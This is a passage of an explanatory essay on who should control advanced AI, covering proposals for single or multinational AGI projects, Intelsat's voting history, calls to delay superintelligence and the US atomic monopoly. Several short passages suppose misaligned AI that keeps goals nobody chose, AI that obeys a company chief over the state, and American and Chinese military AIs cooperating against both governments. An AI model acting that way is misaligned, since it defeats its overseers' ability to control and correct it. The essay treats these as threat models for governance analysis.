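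AI would not remove outside competition so easily. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with so much economic and military power that no rival can destroy it. A sole holder with a decisive strategic advantage might have that much power, but one of several equally strong holders would not. The paper also assumes that people have solved misalignment. If they haven't, the AI may preserve goals that nobody chose.

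Estimates of the chance of a lasting totalitarian world government are little more than guesses. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan as giving a 5 per cent chance that one will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. *Stable totalitarianism* gives a reason to doubt that this will happen. The regime would have to eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change, and no totalitarian state has come close to doing so.

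But every past regime depended on people, so history is only weak evidence about one that didn't. A permanent tyranny would also be so bad that even a small chance of one deserves attention. But that reasoning can justify too much. Bostrom uses something like it to support building a worldwide surveillance system before anyone knows whether a civilisation-destroying invention exists. Caplan thinks that turning to world government to prevent such catastrophes could bring about a greater danger, permanent tyranny. If both dangers are real, choosing between them means comparing two small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

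### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought, 2024) compares the two options on racing, security and the concentration of power. It is a rough research note, published to get feedback.

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies, although teams within the merged project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition, because rival companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. Regulation might reduce the harmful racing without a merger.

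A merged project might gain a longer lead over China by pooling computing power, but it might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Like Aschenbrenner's critics, Hadshar and Davidson worry that China would speed up in response and that a project created to win a race would be reluctant to pause. China might also try to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

A single project would be easier to protect in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more valuable target, and serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably protect the technology better against less capable thieves than against China. They also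 expect that the American government could provide or require strong security at several companies, and critics give Aschenbrenner the same answer.

They expect a merger to concentrate power, though they don't know by how much. It would remove the competitors who have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The rest of the world would get worse access to advanced AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best products. The project would also be closer to the White House, since a president has time to work closely with one project but not many.

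The designers of a single project could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and make its work visible to outsiders. But such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a government could drop them more easily. A company that stops selling its best products loses customers to a rival, whatever the law says, but a state monopoly that stops sharing its models has only broken a rule, which it may by then be powerful enough to change.

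Forethought holds that nobody knows whether centralising would be good or bad. Hadshar and Davidson guess that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They say they could easily be wrong, because strong security might be possible only in a single project, regulators might fail to restrain several companies, or China might be unable to speed up much in response. Someone might also design a single project with checks that work, although Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a convincing plan.

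The case for refusing a merger depends heavily on how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent has more reason to accept more concentrated power if a merger would provide extra months for safety work, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would.

They also think that how well a government designs or regulates projects matters more than how many there are. A single project with strong checks might be better than several companies under bad regulation. But a government competent enough to design a good single project is probably also competent enough to regulate several companies well, so good versions of both are likely to be available together or not at all.

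Some supporters of a merger reply that rising costs will leave room for only one project anyway. That is true only if the market is small compared with the cost of training. Suppose AGI costs $100 billion to train and brings in $250 billion. Two companies that split the market equally would each bring in $125 billion, enough to cover their costs.

### What opponents of government control want instead

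Adam Thierer would leave AI to competing private companies. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he objects to both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or part of the profits. He has in mind several recent proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the government to own half of each large AI company. Some senior Trump administration officials have also held early talks with companies about shares or profit-sharing.

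Thierer sees markets as a way to find out which ideas work. If the government part-owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and their mistakes would affect the whole industry. He adds that government control of information and communications technology has historically endangered free speech as well as innovation. He would address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

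Thierer's economic argument is a good reason to doubt that a government project would deliver the promised benefits quickly. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who accepts slower research in exchange for better security. Thierer also groups together measures that give a government very different amounts of power, from small shareholdings to outright ownership.

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests a different kind of private ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares. In his example, every share carries a right to profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone might buy Class A shares, while the others could be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI.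 Even strategic rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for each country.

The American government could still block unsafe products or stop development until the company met its safety standards, but it would give up the power to take the company over. Bostrom wants American leaders to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company could make a seizure less rewarding by keeping some of its data centres abroad. It could also give several foreign countries electronic keys, so that its American data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries regularly sent their approval.

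Bostrom's case against nationalisation starts with the fact that an American state project would exclude everyone who isn't American, about 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two systems using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share in a national project and foreigners had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. Shares are distributed very unequally, but by this measure they would still spread ownership of AGI a little more widely than nationalisation would.

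The comparison is more convincing for profits than for power. If a company's founders held 1 per cent of its shares, all in Class C, and everyone else held Class A, the founders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom gives his numbers only as an illustration and wants both votes and profits to be widely spread. But he also notes that small groups control Alphabet and Meta, even though both companies are publicly traded.

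He expects wide ownership to make both a seizure and a race less likely. Rich and powerful shareholders would defend the company's property rights, and foreign governments that expected a share of the profits would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The company and the government would each have considerable power over AGI, so neither could act entirely alone. The arrangement would also use existing company law, whereas a new international body might take years to set up. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 brought one leading company somewhat closer to this model.

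However, a share in the profits doesn't guarantee access to the technology. The American government could still forbid a company to serve its foreign shareholders, as it did for a time with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Bostrom acknowledges this problem and doesn't expect China to give up its own projects in exchange for shares. A government would also be most tempted to break the promises when AGI was most valuable.

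Open global investment does not guarantee several holders either, because a company could have millions of owners and still be the only one able to build the technology. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or many. In the single-company version, the government might waive competition law and make it harder for other companies to get advanced chips.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, cares more about which technologies people develop than about who owns the companies behind them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. Better vaccines and cleaner indoor air would protect people from pandemics, and more secure software would protect them from hackers. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.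 When defence is easy, small communities can protect themselves without a powerful ruler, and a would-be conqueror has less to gain.

Buterin's approach could make Bostrom's worldwide surveillance system unnecessary, since a society with good enough defences would not have to stop every attacker in advance. Unlike better policing, it would also help against a government that had turned on its citizens or neighbours. But it works only if people can develop the defences in time. The bomb Bostrom imagines, made from a battery, metal and glass, is frightening because there is no practical defence against it.

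### When several firms become one

Competition between companies might not last. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) accepts that the leading AI companies are close together now, but expects this to change if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. Even if the other companies reached the same speed six months later, they would still be that far behind.

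People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to find weaknesses in software before an attacker does. That works while several companies have systems of similar strength. If one company's AI, say Anthropic's Claude, became vastly more powerful than the rest, Cotra writes, people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect them from Claude. The police and the army would depend on that company too, and if its AI obeyed the company's chief executive instead of the government, the state would in effect be run by double agents. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

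Cotra thinks it is difficult to keep several companies level, and that a closer race leaves each company less time for safety work. Having several holders also may not help against misaligned AI. Companies and countries are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the systems might develop similar faults. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both misaligned, they might cooperate against the two governments.

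She proposes two rules instead. A company that uses a model internally would have to sell anyone access to it, and train its models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive to change this secretly, and an independent body would check that companies complied.

Selling every internal model to everyone would limit exclusive access, but it would also give criminals the most dangerous abilities. Forethought proposes sharing strategic advice widely, giving hacking abilities first to the people who protect critical systems, and keeping military abilities under the supervision of several government bodies. To limit the leader further, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring it to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power is a measure that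 also counts improvements in method. The competitors would still be behind, but the rule would limit how far.

A company won't accept such rules on its own, so a government has to impose them while it is still stronger than the company. But a government strong enough to do this may also be strong enough to take the leading company's place. Linch, a reader, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the executive branch might control the release of models and decide their goals in detail.

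## The case for control by several states, or for waiting

A government that takes over a leading AI company answers, at best, to its own citizens. Some people who trust neither the company nor the government want several states to control the technology jointly, so that none could use it without the others. Others want nobody to build it yet.

The idea of joint control is at least as old as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American offer to put atomic energy under an international authority. Recent proposals for AI differ most on whether states should build the technology together or only agree on rules for it.

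### Three designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. A treaty would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and they suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Member countries would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, look for safer ways to build them, and stop if it could not show that the next step was safe. It would work on narrow scientific problems, such as new medicines, before it attempted general-purpose AI.

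*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would leave most AI development to private companies. Each member state would regulate its own companies to a common safety standard, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and help keep the riskiest systems away from non-members. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the advanced chip supply chain.

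Forethought's researchers doubted that merging the Western companies was wise, but Forethought has also described how a joint project should look if one is created. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) is a work-in-progress note on what follows if AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI could disarm every rival and become a world government in practice. In that case, Forethought would prefer the project to belong to a coalition of democracies under temporary rules. A companion note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives the details.

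| | MAGIC | Chips for Peace | Forethought's coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs, perhaps led by the United States and China | The United States and its democratic allies at first, then most states that accept the rules | Nine founding democracies; other states, including China, may join on lesser terms |
| Votes | No voting rule | No voting rule | In proportion to investment: 52 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for the other founders together |
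| Who may use the technology | Members, once the laboratory has cleared a result for release | Companies and their customers, under national regulation | Whoever the members allow, by a special majority |
| What outsiders get | No advanced chips and no share of the benefits | No advanced chips or frontier AI, except on the members' terms | Cheap but restricted access, a share of the profits and a promise to respect their sovereignty, provided they train no frontier models of their own |

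MAGIC's lack of a voting rule is a serious gap, because its laboratory would have no rivals. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI and leaves world leaders and experts to determine what is safe. If the American and Chinese governments disagreed about what is safe, somebody would need the authority to decide.

O'Keefe's scheme, Chips for Peace, has less need for a voting rule because each state keeps its own industry. But he acknowledges that it probably works best while private companies do most AI development, and that states may find it harder to regulate their own projects. A government that had taken over its country's AI companies could therefore belong to Chips for Peace and still be the only user of its best system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines the two approaches, with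 a treaty to control chips and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs.

The founding countries in Forethought's proposal would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. Votes would be weighted because giving every country an equal vote would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much power as each American. The weights would also be fixed, because if they followed population, a country could seize control after AGI by creating vast numbers of digital citizens.

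Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. To pass one of these, the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

The second condition, the need for five other founders, could become the only restraint on the United States. Up to 23 per cent of the project's shares are for sale to companies and to countries that join later, but shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought all of these shares and the count left out shares without votes, the United States would hold 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two-thirds.

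As well as votes, Forethought proposes measures meant to stop the United States from seizing the project's data centres once they contain AGI. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the engineering proves feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

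### How Intelsat worked

Forethought took much of this design from Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its history. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors chosen by the president, to set up the network with other countries. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. But the government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries.

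The United States kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but found they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The agreement opened for signature in August 1964, only two years after Congress acted.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. COMSAT, representing the United States, had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, but the listed shares add up to 100 only with 61.0.) The negotiators based the shares on estimates of international telephone traffic, and long-distance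 calls to places such as Hawaii increased the American figure.

If the members couldn't agree unanimously, ordinary decisions needed only a majority of votes cast, so COMSAT could win any of them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite and the approval of large contracts, needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's share, so COMSAT had to get those points from its partners. Britain and France together had enough, but Britain and Canada had only 12.15.

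If the members had not settled certain urgent matters after 60 days, an American plan on them needed only 8.5 extra points to pass. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. European countries could therefore delay such a plan but could not block it indefinitely if those three supported it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

New members reduced everyone's share, but the treaty limited the newcomers to 17 per cent in total. Even if they took all of it, the United States would keep 83 per cent of its original 61 per cent, or about 50.6 per cent of the votes.

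In return for these terms, the United States agreed to negotiate permanent ones later. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better bargain later, and the Americans could meanwhile make the important early choices. The talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than the original treaty had intended. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much Americans used the system. They also ended COMSAT's role as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979, and gave countries a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

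American dominance of Intelsat continued to decline. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 1996 that COMSAT held 19 per cent of Intelsat, still the largest single share. By 1999 Intelsat had 143 member countries, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) described it as an organisation the United States "can influence, but not control".

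The United States had lost about two-thirds of its voting share in Intelsat, but it still had considerable influence because Intelsat wanted access to the American market. The committee wanted Intelsat privatised, and its bill would have kept Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until that happened. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. By then it faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War had removed Washington's original motive.

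### Where the comparison with AGI fails

The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat even though it could have kept its advantage by stalling, since the 1964 treaty stayed in force until a new one replaced it. But a satellite network is of little use unless other countries allow ground stations and agree on radio frequencies, and a satellite couldn't help its owner overpower the other members.

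AGI might remove both restraints. If AI speeds up its own development, the leader's advantage could grow during the temporary period, and the leader would have less reason to accept a smaller share when it ended. Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could let the deadline pass. Forethought says it is an open problem whether anyone could enforce such a treaty against a member that strong.

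The allies have more bargaining power before AGI exists than they had in 1964. American companies depend on Taiwanese chip factories and on Dutch machines that nobody else can make, whereas American satellite builders needed no foreign technology. The allies would lose much of that power once the United States owned enough chips to build AGI. Allies who want a share of control therefore have to ask for it early, and the switches and divided weights are meant to make that share last.

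Military and civilian uses are also harder to separate for AGI than for satellites. Armed forces built their own classified satellites and left Intelsat to its commercial work, but the same AGI could run a hospital's records and plan an air campaign, so governments would be more reluctant to share it. Forethought considers a small membership the most practical answer. Fewer members make the project easier to agree on but leave more of the world outside it.

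### A coalition is still a concentration of power

If nine governments alone held AGI, they could dominate the rest of the world as thoroughly as one government could, and outsiders might find them harder to resist. Forethought acknowledges this. Other countries might try to force an American project to give them the model weights by threatening war or cutting off the chipmaking equipment it needs. Such pressure is less likely to work against a coalition that has more military power, controls the whole chip supply chain and has already recruited many of the countries that might have objected.

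Forethought replies that the members would restrain one another. If one government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each would also fear losing power to the rest, so they would insist on safeguards from the start. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the leaders who decide a close vote among several democracies are unlikely to want that.

The paper also argues that the most important step is from one ruler to many. Going from one person in charge to 100 million people with representation multiplies the number who have a say by 100 million, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. Including every country in the project could even bring in more support for authoritarian rule. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64 per cent approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared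 with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join.

The argument is stronger on preventing dictatorship than on preventing domination of other countries. The nine founding countries have roughly 750 million people, so about nine-tenths of humanity would depend on the coalition's promises to share profits and respect their sovereignty. The founders would hold the switches and the pieces of the model, so a country outside the coalition could not stop the machines if it believed those promises had been broken. Forethought's proposal could fix this by giving outside countries some of this control, but Forethought is reluctant to give much formal power to authoritarian governments.

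Shared control also has practical drawbacks. Involving more governments gives spies more places to work, and slower decisions might let a competitor catch up. Forethought tentatively thinks a coalition is the best feasible option, but isn't sure it would be better than well-regulated private companies.

### The asteroid argument for waiting

By 1994 scientists had begun to discuss systems for deflecting asteroids on a collision course with Earth, for example with nuclear explosions. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro advised against building such a system yet, although it might one day save civilisation. In *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection*, a short article in *Nature* that year, they warned that a country able to push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push a harmless one towards it.

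Sagan and Ostro put the chance that a natural impact would cause a global catastrophe at about 1 in 100,000 a year. A perfect deflection system would remove that danger, but it could also be misused to cause an impact. If a deliberate impact would be equally destructive, the system would do more harm than good once the yearly chance of misuse exceeded that figure. Nobody can measure the chance of misuse, but Sagan and Ostro thought twentieth-century history gave little reason to trust governments so completely.

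Waiting would also carry little risk. Astronomers can find large asteroids and predict their paths decades ahead, and nobody can use a catalogue of orbits to move an asteroid. If astronomers found one on a collision course, there would probably be time to build a deflection system.

Critics replied that an asteroid would be a poor weapon. A rough push is enough to make one miss Earth, but steering one onto a chosen country takes much greater precision. The attack might take years, and astronomers could see it coming. A large enough impact would also ruin the attacker, and a state that wanted to destroy its enemies could use nuclear missiles instead. These are good reasons to expect misuse to be rare. But the natural danger is so small that even rare misuse might outweigh it, and a suicidal ruler might not care about the consequences.

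Another reply is that warning might come too late. Astronomers might spot a comet from the outer solar system only months before it hit, and engineers who had never practised deflecting one could fail. Governments have since taken a middle course. Astronomers have found more than 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is known to be on course to hit Earth in the next century. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The test gave engineers some practice without creating a standing force of nuclear-armed rockets.

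The comparison of risks also applies to AI, but waiting could do much more harm. Large asteroids rarely hit anyone, whereas the diseases that AI might cure kill tens of millions of people every year. A rival country's work on AI can also make waiting more dangerous, whereas its work on a deflector doesn't raise the natural risk of an asteroid impact. Someone can therefore accept all of Sagan and Ostro's reasoning about asteroids and still conclude that a few years without advanced AI would do too much harm. That conclusion depends largely on which benefits people would have to give up, and most proposals for delay try to keep as many as possible.

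### The present case for delaying superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

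The statement's preamble gives loss of freedom and human extinction as two of the reasons for concern. The statement's first condition mainly concerns misalignment. The second gives the public a say before anyone builds the technology, which Americans did not have with the atomic bomb. A delay would also allow time for the safeguards that supporters of other positions want, such as rules for military robots, better ways to detect secret loyalties, or a treaty on shared control. Such work is slow even among friendly governments. Intelsat took two years to set up and over eight more to agree on its permanent rules.

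The statement doesn't set out how a ban would work or who would decide whether its conditions had been met. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned about misaligned AI, published a much more detailed proposal in November 2025. Their draft international agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely.

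MIRI's draft forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues had suggested. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times that many. Forethought's draft treaty sets its limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, because Forethought wants its coalition to go on building AI. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models and train smaller ones, with monitoring above 10²² operations. This would preserve much of what AI already does for medicine and business, but it would rule out the general-purpose systems that Amodei expects to produce the fastest cures.

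The draft would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip for training AI in 2023, to keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at about half their top speed would need roughly four years to reach the training limit, so a secret group below the threshold could make only slow progress. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

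### Enforcing a delay

A delay on these terms requires a lot of power. Members would need to know where nearly all the world's advanced chips were, and preferably what they were computing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that checking what the chips were computing would take more research. Members would also have to decide which scientific work was too dangerous to allow, and monitor the people able to do it. If a country went ahead anyway, MIRI's draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or destroy its AI hardware, including by military force.

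These powers could grow over time. When researchers find more efficient methods, a smaller computer can train an equally dangerous model. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a limit with the same effect would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years. Inspectors who began with large data centres would then have to watch universities and small companies. MIRI's proposed ban on some research is meant to slow these gains in efficiency, but it would extend control to research as well as computers.

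Supporters of a delay can reply that the power to forbid a technology is less dangerous than the power to use it. A coalition that inspected chips would not have an army of obedient machines or superhuman advice on staying in power. It would also need much less surveillance than the system Bostrom describes, in which everyone wears a camera, because very few factories make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide.

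The argument for a ban holds only if the enforcers obey it themselves. A government could exempt its armed forces, or claim that it needed secret research to understand what violators might do. The United States and China would each have to let the other inspect the sites where such work might take place, and neither could easily be forced to comply by bombing. Smaller countries would face sanctions or attack for work that the two leaders might do unpunished.

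Someone must also decide when the ban ends. If that decision falls to a joint laboratory that studies superintelligence while everyone else waits, as in MAGIC, its members need a voting rule before they begin. Without such a laboratory, the countries with the most chips and the best researchers will be best placed to resume development, and under MIRI's draft those would probably still be the United States and China.

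## Does sole possession let a government dominate others?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It is the best-documented case of a sole holder, and it gives little support to the idea that possession alone lets a government dictate to others. In those four years the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded the western sectors of Berlin.

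### A small and unready arsenal

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count of American bombs. The department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) still refers to the 1993 release for the years before 1962. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher estimates, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives the same ones.

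| Year | Official count | NRDC's estimate for the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official and NRDC figures probably differ because they are for different dates. The official counts for 1947 and 1948 are for 30 June, and every NRDC figure in the table is the average of that year's official count and the next year's, rounded up to a whole bomb. For 1948, for example, the average of 50 and 170 is 110. If the 1949 count is also for June, the United States had about 190 bombs when its monopoly ended.

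The United States could not have dropped most of its atomic bombs at short notice. In the spring of 1947, none of them was fully assembled. A year later, a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one. When tension over Berlin began to rise in March 1948, the only trained team was in the Pacific, preparing for a test. In January 1948, the Air Force had six trained atomic crews and enough modified B-29 bombers for a single group. The aviator Charles Lindbergh flew with the crews that summer and reported that their average pilot was less skilled than an airline pilot. The number of modified bombers passed 120 by January 1949, but the training problems took longer to fix.

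Very few people knew how weak the force was. In January 1946, military planners who drew up an attack on 20 Soviet cities assumed they could use 196 bombs, but the United States had nine at most. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law on atomic energy, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) brought the speech back to light.

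### What the war plans expected

In 1948 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved Halfmoon, their first plan for a war against the Soviet Union. The planners expected Soviet troops to overrun most of continental Europe, and American bombers were to begin atomic attacks about two weeks into the war. An expanded version in early 1949, Trojan, assigned 133 bombs, more than the country had at the time, to 70 cities and industrial areas, with eight for Moscow.

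The chiefs asked six officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force to work out what such an attack would achieve. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assumed that every bomb would reach its target, an assumption that favoured the Air Force. They estimated that Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity and that as many as 2.7 million people would die. But they expected that the Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of its people, most of whom would become more willing to fight. The attack would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe, though the army would weaken later as it ran short of fuel and equipment.

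Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly, and thought its early use would bring great advantages if other forces followed it up. The chiefs broadly agreed, but they expected more damage to the oil industry than Harmon's group did and regarded the predictions about morale as informed opinion.

Even so, this was a poor basis for an ultimatum. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering. Stalin could reasonably expect his state to survive an attack that killed another 2.7 million, and his army to be on the Atlantic coast by the end of the war.

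### What the monopoly did and did not buy

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped in 1945 that the bomb would give him leverage in the peace negotiations. When the foreign ministers met in London that September, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing that mattered on Romania or Bulgaria. The conference ended without agreement. In Moscow that December, Byrnes settled for token changes to the Romanian and Bulgarian governments. Communists then took full control of one country after another, rigging the Polish election of January 1947 and seizing power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

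Stalin did back down elsewhere. He cancelled a landing on the Japanese island of Hokkaido in August 1945 after Truman refused him an occupation zone there, and he withdrew his troops from northern Iran in May 1946. The bomb may have influenced both decisions. Truman later claimed to have sent an ultimatum over Iran, but historians have found no record of one, and Stalin had also secured the promise of an oil agreement before he withdrew.

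In June 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain. This was the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin never ordered his forces to shoot down the cargo planes supplying the city, perhaps partly because he feared an atomic war. But the American monopoly had not stopped him from starting the blockade, and he ended it in May 1949 because the airlift had worked.

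This suggests that the bomb was more useful for discouraging a new attack than for forcing an army off land it already held. It may have protected Western Europe, although nobody can be sure that Stalin wanted to invade. It did make it cheaper for Washington to promise protection, since the United States didn't have to match the Soviet army soldier for soldier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* traces both Truman's emphasis on atomic deterrence and the founding of NATO in 1949 to the Soviet takeovers and the blockade, which the American monopoly had failed to prevent.

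### Proposals to exploit it

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze Soviet cities if they stayed.

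The most surprising advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Britain had imprisoned in 1918 for writing against the First World War. Russell believed that a war between two atomic powers could end civilisation, and that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent one. He thought the United States could create such a government only while it alone had the bomb. In autumn 1945 he proposed that it form a confederation with its allies and invite the Soviet Union to join. Under his proposal, a Soviet refusal could become grounds for war.

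He argued this more forcefully after the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. In a speech in December 1947, he suggested an alliance so powerful that it could tell the Soviet Union to accept its terms or face war. He thought Moscow would probably give way. If it didn't, he believed a war fought soon would at least leave survivors who could set up a single government, whereas a later war between two atomic powers might not.

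In a letter of May 1948, Russell accepted that the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe in such a war, and that it would take centuries to recover what was lost. He still thought the war would be worth fighting. For some years he denied that he had ever supported the idea, but he acknowledged in a 1959 BBC interview that he had. He added that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

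His argument has the same structure as Bostrom's case for a strong world authority, and a similar weakness. It depends on the threat working, because the war that follows a failed threat is close to the disaster it was supposed to prevent. It also assumes that the United States would submit to the confederation it had forced on the world.

### Why the United States held back

The political scientist George Quester asked in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) why the United States didn't use the bomb, or the threat of it, to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power. Possible explanations include a shortage of bombs, the Soviet armies in Europe, moral restraint and public opinion.

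The shortage of bombs was real until at least 1948, but the government was partly responsible for it. Many scientists and engineers left the project after the war, and officials saw little urgency in stockpiling a design they already considered obsolete. Once they wanted more bombs, the stockpile grew from 13 to 170 in two years. A government planning to coerce Moscow would have started building them sooner. Most of the people who might have urged an ultimatum did not know how few bombs there were, so they can't have kept quiet because of the shortage.

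The Soviet army was a bigger reason that the American nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. If the United States had attacked Soviet cities, the Soviet army would have occupied the Western European countries that the United States most wanted to protect, and 170 atomic bombs could not have stopped it.

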